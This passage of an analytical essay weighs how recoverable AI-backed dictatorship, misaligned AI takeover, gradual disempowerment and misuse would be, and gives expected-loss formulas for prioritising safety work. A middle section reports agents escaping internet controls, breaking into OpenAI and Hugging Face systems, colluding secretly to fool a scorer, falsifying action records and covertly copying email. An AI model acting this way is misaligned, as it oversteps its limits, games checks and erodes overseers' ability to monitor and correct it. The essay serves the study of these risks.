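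A ruler could also try to remove the desire for change. MacAskill thinks that most future minds will probably be artificial, and that their designers will choose what those minds want. A dictator who designed his subjects to approve of him would not need to spy on them or threaten them. He could alter himself too. A religious zealot, for example, might make himself unable to lose his faith, whatever the evidence. Such a regime would be hard to overthrow partly because nobody living under it would see any reason to try.

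### Surviving long enough to become permanent

None of these methods has to be ready when the ruler takes power. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers keep ahead of threats to their rule by securing their position for ten years, using those years to secure the next twenty, and using those to secure the next forty.

How long a regime is likely to last depends heavily on whether its risk of falling declines over time, as some invented numbers illustrate. A regime with a constant 0.1% chance of falling each year would be far more stable than the average monarchy. It would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. If it instead had a 5% chance of falling in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, and 5% in each later period twice as long as the last, it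 would have about a 60% chance of lasting more than ten thousand years. If this risk also halved from each period to the next, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

Even a regime that is extremely stable by historical standards would therefore not be permanent unless its yearly risk of losing power kept falling, and nobody knows whether it would. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is a much fuller treatment, but it too is an argument about what future technology would allow, and no experiment or historical case could confirm it.

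MacAskill argues against the intuition, which Hutchinson partly shares, that the effects of almost everything except extinction fade over time. He says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Someone could accept that estimate and still think most AI-backed dictatorships would eventually fall.

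### What might still break the regime

A simple objection to all this is that nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. New inventions have upset many regimes, but a civilisation might one day have almost nothing left to discover. Better forecasting would also help its rulers prepare for droughts and diseases.

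The reply is reasonable about a distant future in which inventions have run out, but less so about the years just after a takeover. AI would then be quickly producing new weapons, ways to persuade people and kinds of mind, and the ruler would have to master each before anyone could use it against him. MacAskill thinks this turmoil would give the powerful strong reasons to build surveillance and other means of control. It would also give their opponents more openings than a settled world would. Which effect would be larger probably depends on whether the ruler's systems stayed well ahead of everyone else's.

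The founders of an AI-backed regime might also agree on how to take power and then quarrel about religion, the succession or what to do with the rest of the galaxy. If each controlled some of the AI systems, they would have to compromise before they could lock anything in, and the compromise might leave room for several ways of life. But they could also fight until one of them won, or have AI systems enforce an agreement to share power forever, so divisions among the rulers do not guarantee change.

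A ruler could also change his mind. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values. But he considers such reflection less likely under a dictatorship, since people often improve their moral views when others challenge them, and a dictator need never meet anyone who disagrees with him. Davidson's doubts about the character of successful usurpers also suggest that such reflection is less likely. A ruler might instead ask a superhuman adviser what he would believe if he knew more and thought more clearly, and follow its answer. But an intent-aligned system would help him equally well if he asked how to stay in power.

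Time could either help or hurt the chances of undoing AI-backed human rule. A ruler who lives for centuries has that long to grow bored, lonely or ashamed, and he needs to relent only once. But that chance disappears if he alters his own mind so that he can never doubt himself, or hands control to an AI with fixed instructions, so it may only be possible to persuade him before then.

In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not really at issue. Hanson's correction is fair, but a billion years of tyranny could use up much of what people hoped to save, and aliens who ended it would have no particular reason to return control to humanity.

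### One country, a leading country and the world

How many of these ways out remain depends mainly on how much of the world the ruler controls. If a faction has seized one country while rivals of similar strength remain, foreign governments could shelter its opponents, broadcast to its people, refuse to trade with it or defeat it in a war. The faction would also have to keep up with its rivals' technology, which might require employing talented people it could not fully trust.

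The regime could still last. MacAskill notes that a single country could use AI to lock in its institutions, and could keep them indefinitely if it held a stable share of world power. That would be easier if new weapons favoured defenders over attackers. Later weapons took away the advantage that castles and trenches once gave defenders, but if technological progress had ended, no new weapon could do the same. The country's people might then never be free, but most of humanity's future could still turn out well because other countries would decide most of it. On the long-term definition of recoverability, the world could recover from such a takeover even if the country never did.

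A coup in the country that leads in AI would be much more dangerous. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, since even a small lead could soon become decisive. People who took over that country would inherit its lead, but they would still need to secure their position at home, which would give foreign rivals and domestic opponents a chance to act. That period might last for years if AI progress were slow, allowing other countries to catch up, or for months if it were fast. Rivals who expected to be helpless by the following year might also attack at once, risking a catastrophic war.

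This second case is therefore unlikely to last. Either the country's lead shrinks and it becomes one dictatorship among several powers, or the lead grows until the country's rulers can dictate to everyone. Efforts to help people recover from such a coup would do far more good in the first months after it than later.

No foreign power could defeat a single world ruler, and the other ways his rule could end would become less likely too. Dissidents would have nowhere to flee, and no free country would exist to show people that they could live differently. The ruler would not need talented but unreliable engineers to keep up with foreign competitors, and his mistakes would be less dangerous to him because no foreign enemy could exploit them. The remaining hopes would be a conflict among the people or AI systems closest to him, a technical failure in his system of control, or a change in what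 he wanted.

Recoverability may be far lower in this case than in the first because separate countries give humanity separate chances. Suppose five powers each have a 50% chance of ending up under permanent tyranny. If their fates are independent, the chance that all five do is about 3%. If a single ruler governs the whole world and has the same chance of making his tyranny permanent, there is a 50% chance that everyone ends up under permanent tyranny. Real countries copy and threaten one another, so the gap would be smaller than this, but it would probably still be large, even if the world ruler were no crueller or cleverer than the leader of one faction.

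In criticising MacAskill, Hanson reads him as wanting civilisation to create a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, so that no one set of values entrenches itself too early. A would-be world ruler who captured such an institution would avoid most of the work of defeating separate governments.

### Whether settling space would make it permanent

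Space settlement might make the division of power permanent, and the first steps could come surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

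The effect depends on whether people in one star system could conquer another. If defenders had an overwhelming advantage, whoever reached a system first could keep it for as long as they liked. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups strongest at the time of settlement would own nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Star systems could change hands later only if their owners traded them or gave them away.

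That would make a world ruler's victory close to permanent. His AI systems could carry his constitution to billions of stars, and a revolution on Earth might have no effect there. But if the first settlers came from many free countries, the same advantage for defenders would protect their independence, so early settlement would preserve whatever mixture of freedom and tyranny existed when the ships left. The advantage would also protect rebels, since a colony that broke away could stay free even if the ruler kept every other star system.

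A revolution could sometimes still change the outcome after the ships had launched. In MacAskill's example, the machines build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions from home. If they would obey whatever government held power on Earth, people who overthrew the ruler during the voyage could still redirect them, at least where the ships had many years left to travel. But if he had designed them to obey only him, or to ignore any change to his original orders, the revolution would come too late to affect those stars.

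## Whether a misaligned takeover or a misuse catastrophe could be undone

Human rulers have lost power by dying, losing the support of insiders or the public, losing wars, and sometimes choosing to give it up. Almost none of these would remove a misaligned AI that had taken over the world, so most people who write about such a takeover expect it to be permanent. A misuse catastrophe would usually leave survivors, with nobody trying to stop them from rebuilding, but it could also leave the means to cause another one.

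### Why a completed takeover would probably last

Like the AI systems that might enforce a dictator's rule, a misaligned AI would not age and could keep copies of itself in many places. It would not need generals or ministers who might turn against it. People could rebel, but the AI would already have beaten them when they still had armies and factories, and no foreign power would be left to help.

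A human dictator might also change his mind. An AI might too, but if MIRI is right, it would try to keep its current goals and stop anyone else from changing them.

A misaligned AI would also have reason to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people might be easier than watching all of them well enough to catch every attempt. Either way, humanity would be unlikely to get another try.

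The AI could still lose power to other AI systems. If it built a more capable successor, it would face its own alignment problem, and the successor might have different goals. Several systems with different goals might also share control of the world for a while and then fight over it. Neither event would put people back in charge, unless the fighting destroyed so much that humans were again the most capable beings left.

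An attempted takeover might also never be completed. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, uses "takeover" for cases in which misaligned systems seize effectively all power, which leaves people almost nothing to resist with. Systems that controlled one company, or a large part of the internet, would still face governments, armies and other AI systems. The reasons for expecting permanence apply much less to these systems, so the chance of recovery depends heavily on how long an attempted takeover would stay incomplete.

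### Whether people would survive

MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. It might do so without trying to. AISafety.info suggests that a technologically advanced machine civilisation might capture all the sun's energy, change the atmosphere or use the Earth's surface for building materials, and any of these would end human life.

William MacAskill thinks survival is much more likely. Replying to readers of Hutchinson's post, he put the chance that humans would still exist after 2100, if AI had disempowered them, at more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. His main reason is that keeping people alive would take few resources. He estimates that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. AI systems could also take power without killing everybody, so people would survive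 if even a few systems had a slight reason to keep them alive, such as a promise made to human allies during the takeover, nostalgia, or an interest in running experiments on them.

Greenblatt is more pessimistic than MacAskill but much less pessimistic than MIRI. He guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. More than half of that 25% comes from industrial expansion, in which machines build so fast that they boil the oceans or dismantle the planet. Keeping people alive through this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI systems would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

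He thinks the systems are about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to accept that loss, and that there is about a 20% chance a small motive wouldn't be enough. The systems might be very impatient, or too busy racing one another to spare the resources. They might also never get round to it, as human organisations rarely do well at small, undemanding tasks unrelated to their main work. Together, these guesses give a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for systems that cared more than a little, or that didn't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from expansion at about 15%.

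Greenblatt adds about 4% for systems that have killing people as a goal and about 5% for the takeover itself, since killing many people might help the systems gain or keep power. He would still expect about 35% of people to die if humanity survived, which brings his total to about half. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

A commenter accepted much of this reasoning but put the chance that AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. In the commenter's view, developers who could train a system to care about actual people would probably have trained it well enough to prevent the takeover. If the training only partly worked, the system might value something that resembled people, such as crude simulations that constantly praised its work.

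The disagreement is mostly about whether an AI would have a motive to keep people alive, since hardly anyone involved claims that doing so would take many resources. The commenter's objection is strong against the hope that training would leave the AI with some real concern for humans. It is weaker against MacAskill's other reasons, because an AI could keep a promise or run experiments without caring about anyone, although surviving only as experimental subjects would be a bad outcome for humanity.

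### Why survival would not bring back control

Greenblatt doubts that these estimates should change what most people work on. He thinks someone who used to expect 90% of people to die and now expects 25% to die should act in much the same way, because misaligned systems would control the future in either case.

An AI system would lose very little by giving up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, but it could lose nearly everything it wanted by handing back control. Weak motives that might lead AI systems to spare humanity are therefore no reason to expect them to give up power. Greenblatt imagines that survivors might live in a shelter while machines destroyed the biosphere, or as scanned minds on a computer, which might take only a trillionth of the available resources. People living like that could not build a rival AI, and the systems in control could decide what they learned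 and how many of them there were.

A civilisation built by the AI systems would probably not make up for the loss either. AISafety.info argues that a misaligned AI would build large and complicated things, but would have no reason to create joy or consciousness unless they helped it do so, which is unlikely. Humanity has also improved its values by thinking about them, and an AI would not continue that process just because it was good at achieving goals.

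An AI with decent aims, which Davidson thinks is possible, might seize power to prevent a war and later return it. But people could not force it to give power back, and relying on it to do so means assuming that it was already fairly well aligned.

For people alive at the time, the difference between 25% and 90% of them dying would be enormous. Greenblatt notes that some measures might reduce the deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they could not prevent a successful one later. Someone who cares mainly about present lives has reason to support such measures, though they would do little for long-term recoverability.

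### Losing control with no takeover

A sudden takeover would happen at an identifiable time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could also lose control without any such moment, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments can't run without human labour. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. If machines did the work, much less money would go to workers, and governments would lose much of their selfish reason to look after citizens, as has already happened in some oil-rich states. Firms and countries that kept humans in charge would be outcompeted by those that didn't.

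Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income as a remedy, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. In the milder version of their scenario, people grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

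Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but they leave open where any tipping points are and believe people can still intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough by itself, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly treats humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset goals.

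On this test, reversal would be easiest while people still did much of the work, because a government could then restrict AI with losses that voters might accept. Later, machines might do nearly everything but still follow orders. People could in principle order them to hand back work and decisions, and no hostile system would resist. But any country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so recovery would need a difficult international agreement. Recovery would become about as unlikely as after a takeover only when nobody's orders had any effect, perhaps because AI systems owned most assets and wrote laws that no human could follow.

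Lost skills could rule out reversal sooner. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive that institutions would rationally spend the money on AI instead. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to get it back. That figure should be treated with caution because it depends on the model's assumptions, and countries have trained whole new professions within a generation when they had teachers and books. The model also implies, more plausibly, that people would be most vulnerable if AI never failed, because they would never have to practise. The proposed remedy is regular drills in which people do the work themselves.

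*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption and that people never challenge it. The criticism has some force, since workers who lost their incomes would have good reason to object while they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make those objections less effective. The outcome probably depends a lot on who is hurt first. Mass unemployment would provoke resistance early, but if most people were growing richer, they might not see a reason to resist until it was too late.

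Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in human extinction. He thinks people would most likely give up control between 2030 and 2040, and that the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050. Few people are so pessimistic, and the dates are guesses, but on his timetable humanity would lose the chance to recover years before the worst of the harm.

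### Failures that people have contained

People have already lost control of AI systems briefly and regained it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *June 2026 progress report* explains that METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

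In July, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult computer-security tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules, and some refused to take part.

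The Record reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and by the next day investigators had connected it to the intrusion. OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the system mainly responsible. It also delayed some of its most advanced training.

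The response was less impressive than this suggests. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the affected system, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply a week before OpenAI's alarm, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

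Other cases varied in seriousness. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes three in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. In some such incidents, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but accidentally left a route to the internet open. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that the agent never ran them.

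These cases are good evidence that a company can stop agents of this strength once it knows about them. The agents in the July incident depended largely on computers that OpenAI could turn off, and they were trying to pass a test rather than to survive. OpenAI found that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. The incident also somewhat supports Shlegeris's suggestion that researchers might get to study misbehaving systems while those systems are still weak.

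These incidents are much weaker evidence about more capable systems, which might hide better or run on machines that the company doesn't control. Some agents in the July incident worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries. Those entries were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, but people would rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done. The record of incidents is also selective, because it includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

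Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, argues that the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators. To her, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She expects leading agents to be capable of a lasting, hidden rogue deployment within another six months. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security until they controlled AI development. She is not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

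One reader listed ways AI might seize power, such as a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the first step by then. That reading seems right, but it is the later steps that would make the loss permanent, and the July incident is very little evidence of how hard those steps are.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar warning in September that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI could stop agents that ran on its own machines, but no single company could switch off a botnet running on everyone else's. People might still clear it out eventually, because infecting office computers would not by itself give it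 control of armies or power stations, but it could do a great deal of damage in the meantime.

### Recovering from misuse

Misuse of AI can do terrible harm even when the AI has very little autonomy because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, it may begin with a system working as intended. Survivors of an engineered epidemic would face grief and shortages, but they would not face something more capable than themselves working against them.

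Some people would probably survive even a very deadly attack, since humans live in many places and under very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think that anyone predicting extinction needs to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. To count as having recovered, survivors would need only enough knowledge, people and equipment for a viable human future, even if they never rebuilt today's institutions. An attack could destroy that capacity without killing everyone, and Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" might leave no survivors, but both claims are much harder to establish than the claim that AI could help someone kill a great many people.

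Removing the cause of a catastrophe may be harder than rebuilding after it. OpenAI could isolate the model behind the July incident because it held the weights. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. A later ban would stop law-abiding companies from offering the model, but it would not stop a group planning an attack that had already downloaded it. Dangerous knowledge is just as hard to withdraw once it has spread. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may use such abilities deliberately.

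People might recover from each attack and remain in danger of another. Suppose humanity would recover from 95% of attacks of a certain kind, and one happened every ten years. Each attack would carry a 5% chance of permanent ruin, so if nothing else changed, the chance of permanent ruin over a century would be about 40%.

But people would presumably learn from the first attack. If better defences after each attack halved the chance that the next would cause permanent ruin, the total chance would stay just under 10%, however many attacks followed. Defenders can sometimes do better. A software flaw becomes nearly harmless once everyone has fixed it, even if criminals still know about it. Protection against disease takes longer, because people have to develop vaccines, manufacture equipment and distribute both. A second attack might come before they had finished, and a badly damaged society would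 be slower to prepare for it.

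## How beliefs about recovery turn into priorities

Someone may expect a misaligned takeover to be permanent and an AI-backed dictator to fall eventually. To decide how much that difference should affect their choice of work, they also need to estimate how likely each failure is, how much it would destroy and what further work on it would achieve. Most of these estimates are guesses, but a short calculation can identify the ones that matter most.

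### From recovery to expected loss

Let r be the chance that people recover from a failure. Let T be the loss they suffer before they recover and V the loss if they never do, both measured as shares of the value that the future could have held. The average loss from the failure, L, is then:

L = rT + (1 − r)V

T would include the people a dictator killed before his fall, and whatever humanity could have achieved in the meantime. Someone who takes the long-term view will usually give T a small value, because a few bad decades are a tiny part of the future, while someone who cares more about people alive at the time will give it a larger one. For a danger that can recur, such as engineered epidemics, r has to be the chance of recovering from every occurrence.

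If a failure has probability P and would cause a loss L, its expected loss is PL. One more person working on prevention would avert only a tiny part of that loss. The amount depends on how tractable the problem is (k) and how much effort already goes into it (N).

A common assumption is that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort removes the same share of the expected loss. The total benefit then grows as kPL × ln N. If k is 0.1, each doubling removes about 7% of the expected loss. The value of one more unit of work is proportional to kPL/N, so if two problems were otherwise alike, ten more researchers would achieve about ten times as much in a field of 100 people as in a field of 1,000.

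### A worked example

All the inputs below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to work with and roughly in line with the view that human rule would be easier to undo than AI rule.

| | P | r | T | V | L | PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8575 | 0.0858 |
| Human takeover | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.0155 |

The expected loss from misaligned takeover is about 5.5 times the expected loss from AI-enabled power concentration. If the two problems are equally tractable, one more person therefore does more good by working against power concentration whenever misalignment already receives more than 5.5 times as much effort. MacAskill estimated that it receives 10 to 100 times as much. In that range, the person would do about 1.8 to 18 times as much good by working against power concentration.

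If people would recover from 95% of human takeovers, L for human takeover falls from 0.31 to 0.049, and the break-even gap rises to about 35. Misalignment work would be 3.5 times as valuable as work against power concentration if the gap is 10, but about a third as valuable if the gap is 100. To choose between the two, someone who is confident that human takeovers are recoverable therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of the effort gap, and nobody has one.

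The break-even gap passes 10 when r for human takeover reaches about 0.74. Anyone who accepts the other assumptions and thinks recovery is less likely than that should favour work against power concentration across MacAskill's whole range. Even if recovery were certain, the break-even gap would be only about 86, because every human takeover would still cause the temporary loss T.

The same ratios also give the best way to divide a whole field's effort. If returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally tractable, total benefit is greatest when effort on each problem is proportional to its expected loss. Out of 1,100 people, about 170 would work against human takeover if r were 0.5, and about 30 if it were 0.95. Hadshar's "few dozen" would be far too few in the first case and about right in the second. In both cases, most of them would work on misalignment, even though the next person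 might do more good elsewhere.

### How much the other guesses matter

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even gap a long way:

| Changed assumption | Break-even gap if r = 0.5 for human takeover | Break-even gap if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 35 |
| Alignment is twice as tractable | 11 | 70 |
| Misaligned takeover has a 35% probability | 19 | 120 |
| Human takeover has a 1.8% probability | 15 | 97 |
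| Human takeover has an 18% probability | 1.5 | 10 |
| The two values of V are swapped | 2.5 | 18 |
| T is 0.2 for both failures | 4.3 | 8 |
| Returns diminish more slowly | 31 | 1,200 |

The 35% is Shlegeris's estimate for AI takeover. The two probabilities for human takeover come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios. Its members' guesses of the chance that a company's chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takeover. If the chance of misaligned takeover is 10%, the overall range is 1.8% to 18%. These guesses leave out presidents and generals, so the total for human takeover should be higher. The members work closely together and have thought about the same scenario, but their guesses still differ by a factor of ten, more than the factor of about six between the two values of r.

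The T row matters most to someone who expects recovery. When r is 0.95, the suffering before recovery accounts for almost 40% of the loss from human takeover, even if T is 0.02. Raising T to 0.2 cuts the break-even gap from 35 to about 8. So someone who gives a lot of weight to the victims of a temporary tyranny can be very confident that it would end and still think preventing it is urgent.

The last row replaces logarithmic returns with a rule under which one more person's work is worth half as much when the field is four times as large. If one field is 100 times as large as the other, the smaller field then has only a tenfold advantage. There is little evidence about which rule is closer to the truth for either problem. The logarithmic rule also implies, absurdly, that the first hour of work in a field is infinitely valuable. In practice, early work on a new problem may achieve less than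 later work. The formula is therefore safer for comparing two established fields than for estimating what the first few dozen people in a field will accomplish.

Equal tractability is also just an assumption made for convenience. MIRI doubts that even a crash programme would solve alignment in time, while Hadshar finds the tractability of power concentration hard to judge because so few people have worked on it. A person's own skills can easily matter more than the average tractability of either field. A constitutional lawyer might be twenty times as useful on power concentration as on alignment, which would outweigh almost every change in the table.

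### What to count as effort

MacAskill's range compares work on power concentration with all AI safety work, some of which already protects against power grabs. If a tenth of AI safety work protects against them as well as dedicated work would, the effort against human takeover is at least a tenth of the effort on AI safety, however few people specialise in it. A claimed 10-fold gap then shrinks to 5-fold, and a 100-fold gap to about 9-fold. If r is 0.5, the break-even point of 5.5 falls inside this new range. If r is 0.95, the whole range is far below the break-even point, so further misalignment work looks better.

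How much credit existing safety work deserves depends on the kind of takeover. Searching a model for hidden goals could expose loyalties that a chief executive had secretly built into it, but it does nothing to stop a president who openly orders his systems to put his instructions above the law. Work on that second danger may be almost as scarce as the headcounts suggest.

N should also include the work that other people will do before the danger arrives. If ten times as many people will study power concentration by the time a coup becomes possible, the field is less neglected than it looks today. Alignment may also be less neglected than it looks, if companies spend heavily on it once they start losing customers because of failures.

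### Which takeovers further work would prevent

The table uses the average loss from each kind of takeover, but one more researcher affects only the cases in which a little more work would prevent the takeover. A commenter on Davidson's note argued that the AI systems in those cases are more likely to have kept some human values. Developers would have come close to aligning them, so they might use the future better than the average AI that takes over. If V for these cases were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the break-even gap would fall from 5.5 to 3.7.

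The same reasoning applies to coups. If slightly better safeguards would have stopped a coup, it was probably a close contest, and its leader may have more surviving opponents than a usurper who faced no resistance. A marginal human takeover may therefore be easier to undo than an average one, which pushes the break-even gap back up.

Another commenter on the note thought Davidson was right to consider human takeover worse if alignment turns out to be easy, but wrong if it is hard. An average of those two cases should give more weight to the hard one, since most misaligned takeovers would happen there. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If alignment is easy, the chance of a misaligned takeover is 2% and V is 0.4. If it is hard, the chance is 18% and V is 0.95. The overall chance is 10%, as in the worked example, but nine in ten misaligned takeovers happen in the hard case. The average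 V across misaligned takeovers is therefore about 0.9, compared with 0.675 if both cases are weighted equally.

Davidson himself gives reasons to doubt a low V for human rule. For example, a human usurper might not care whether humanity eventually goes extinct. The usual argument that human rulers at least want other humans around would then not apply to him, and survivors could lose their chance of recovery after he secured his position.

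### Being unsure about recovery

The evidence discussed earlier is consistent with very different values of r for both kinds of takeover. But L changes by the same amount for each percentage point of r, so a person who cares about expected loss can use their average estimate of r, as long as they average before dividing.

Suppose someone gives equal odds to r being 0.95 or 0.05 for human takeover. The average r is 0.5, so the correct break-even gap is 5.5. Averaging the break-even gaps for the two values, 35 and 3, gives 19, which is too high because averaging the gaps puts too little weight on the possibility that human rule is nearly permanent. That possibility contributes most of the expected loss.

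Small doubts have a large effect for the same reason. Someone might be 90% sure that r is 0.95 but allow a 10% chance that nobody could ever remove an AI-backed ruler. Their average r is 0.855, and their break-even gap is about 16, less than half of the 35 they would get by ignoring the doubt. History can support a high r for ordinary dictators, but it can't rule out that 10% chance unless it is also a very good guide to AI-backed ones.

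Using the averages of r and P gives the wrong expected loss when the two are correlated, and they probably are. The AI systems that would make a coup easy would also make the new ruler hard to remove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be powerful enough to make the probability of human takeover 8% and r 0.2. Otherwise the probability is 2% and r is 0.8. The averages are still 5% and 0.5, but the expected loss is about a third higher than in the worked example, and the break-even gap falls from 5.5 to about 4.

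### Whether recoverable failures can wait

The formula gives little support to the rule that people should deal with permanent dangers first and leave recoverable ones until afterwards. L already includes a discount for the chance that people will repair the damage, so postponing work because the damage is repairable would apply that discount twice.

A high r may also depend on somebody preparing for recovery. If people could remove a dictator only because another country had kept its own advanced AI, r depends on that country's decisions before the coup. Anyone who relies on such preparations should count the resources they take.

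The order in which the dangers arrive is a better reason for postponing one kind of work. If AI-enabled coups became possible ten years after misaligned takeover did, some work on preventing coups could wait, and the people who did it later would know more. But a coup may need less capable AI than a misaligned takeover does, so it could become possible first. Institutions also change slowly, so work on a safeguard that takes eight years to pass into law has to start much earlier than work on a technical tool that takes eight months to build.

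Waiting makes most sense when people could do the work equally well after the failure. For instance, they could study the causes of a failed coup afterwards, but they could not buy an army's robots from several independent suppliers after one man had taken command of them all.

### Work that improves recovery

Most work on these problems aims to lower P, but raising r also reduces expected loss. In the worked example, raising r for human takeover from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the expected loss by about 19%, the same effect as preventing almost a fifth of human takeovers. Raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut the loss almost in half, because the share of takeovers that are permanent would fall from 5% to 1%, while the harm before recovery would remain.

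For human takeover, this work would try to preserve the ways out described earlier. It might help foreign countries stay strong enough to shelter a usurper's opponents, or postpone space settlement so that a revolution on Earth would still affect most of the future. For misuse, it could mean maintaining vaccine factories and food supplies that would remain usable after a disaster. For a gradual loss of control, it could mean ensuring that enough people can still do essential work without AI.

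A ten-point increase in r for misaligned takeover would save almost three times as much as the same increase for human takeover, because both P and V are larger, but it would probably be much harder to achieve. The better opportunities are likely to come while an attempted takeover is still under way. Work on containing such attempts could count as prevention or recovery, depending on when the failure is taken to begin, but it should not count as both.

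Recovery and prevention are partial substitutes. Preventing one human takeover saves only about a sixth as much when r is 0.95 as when r is 0.5. However, a good chance of recovery might discourage plotters. A general who expected the army to regain its robots within a week would have less reason to seize them, so work that raised r could also lower P.

Recovery plans could help the wrong people. A secret override that let deposed officials retake an army of robots would also let one of those officials stage a coup. A stockpile of vaccines has no comparable danger. Recovery work is safest when it helps many people survive or resist without enabling anyone to take command.

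Some work could also lower V by making a takeover less bad if it happens and lasts. Instead of the automated training tasks that worry him, Davidson suggests training a programming system inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers. Developers would sometimes check whether it had treated both groups well. He thinks this would make the system less likely to take over and more likely to create a good future if it did. Lowering V for misaligned takeover from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce the expected loss by about 11%, even if P stayed the same.

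### Whether one takeover could prevent another

The calculation so far assumes that AI takeover and human takeover are separate dangers, but one could pre-empt the other. Davidson claimed that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were a tenth as bad as AI takeover. That claim drew an objection on these grounds in the discussion of the post introducing Forethought's report on coups.

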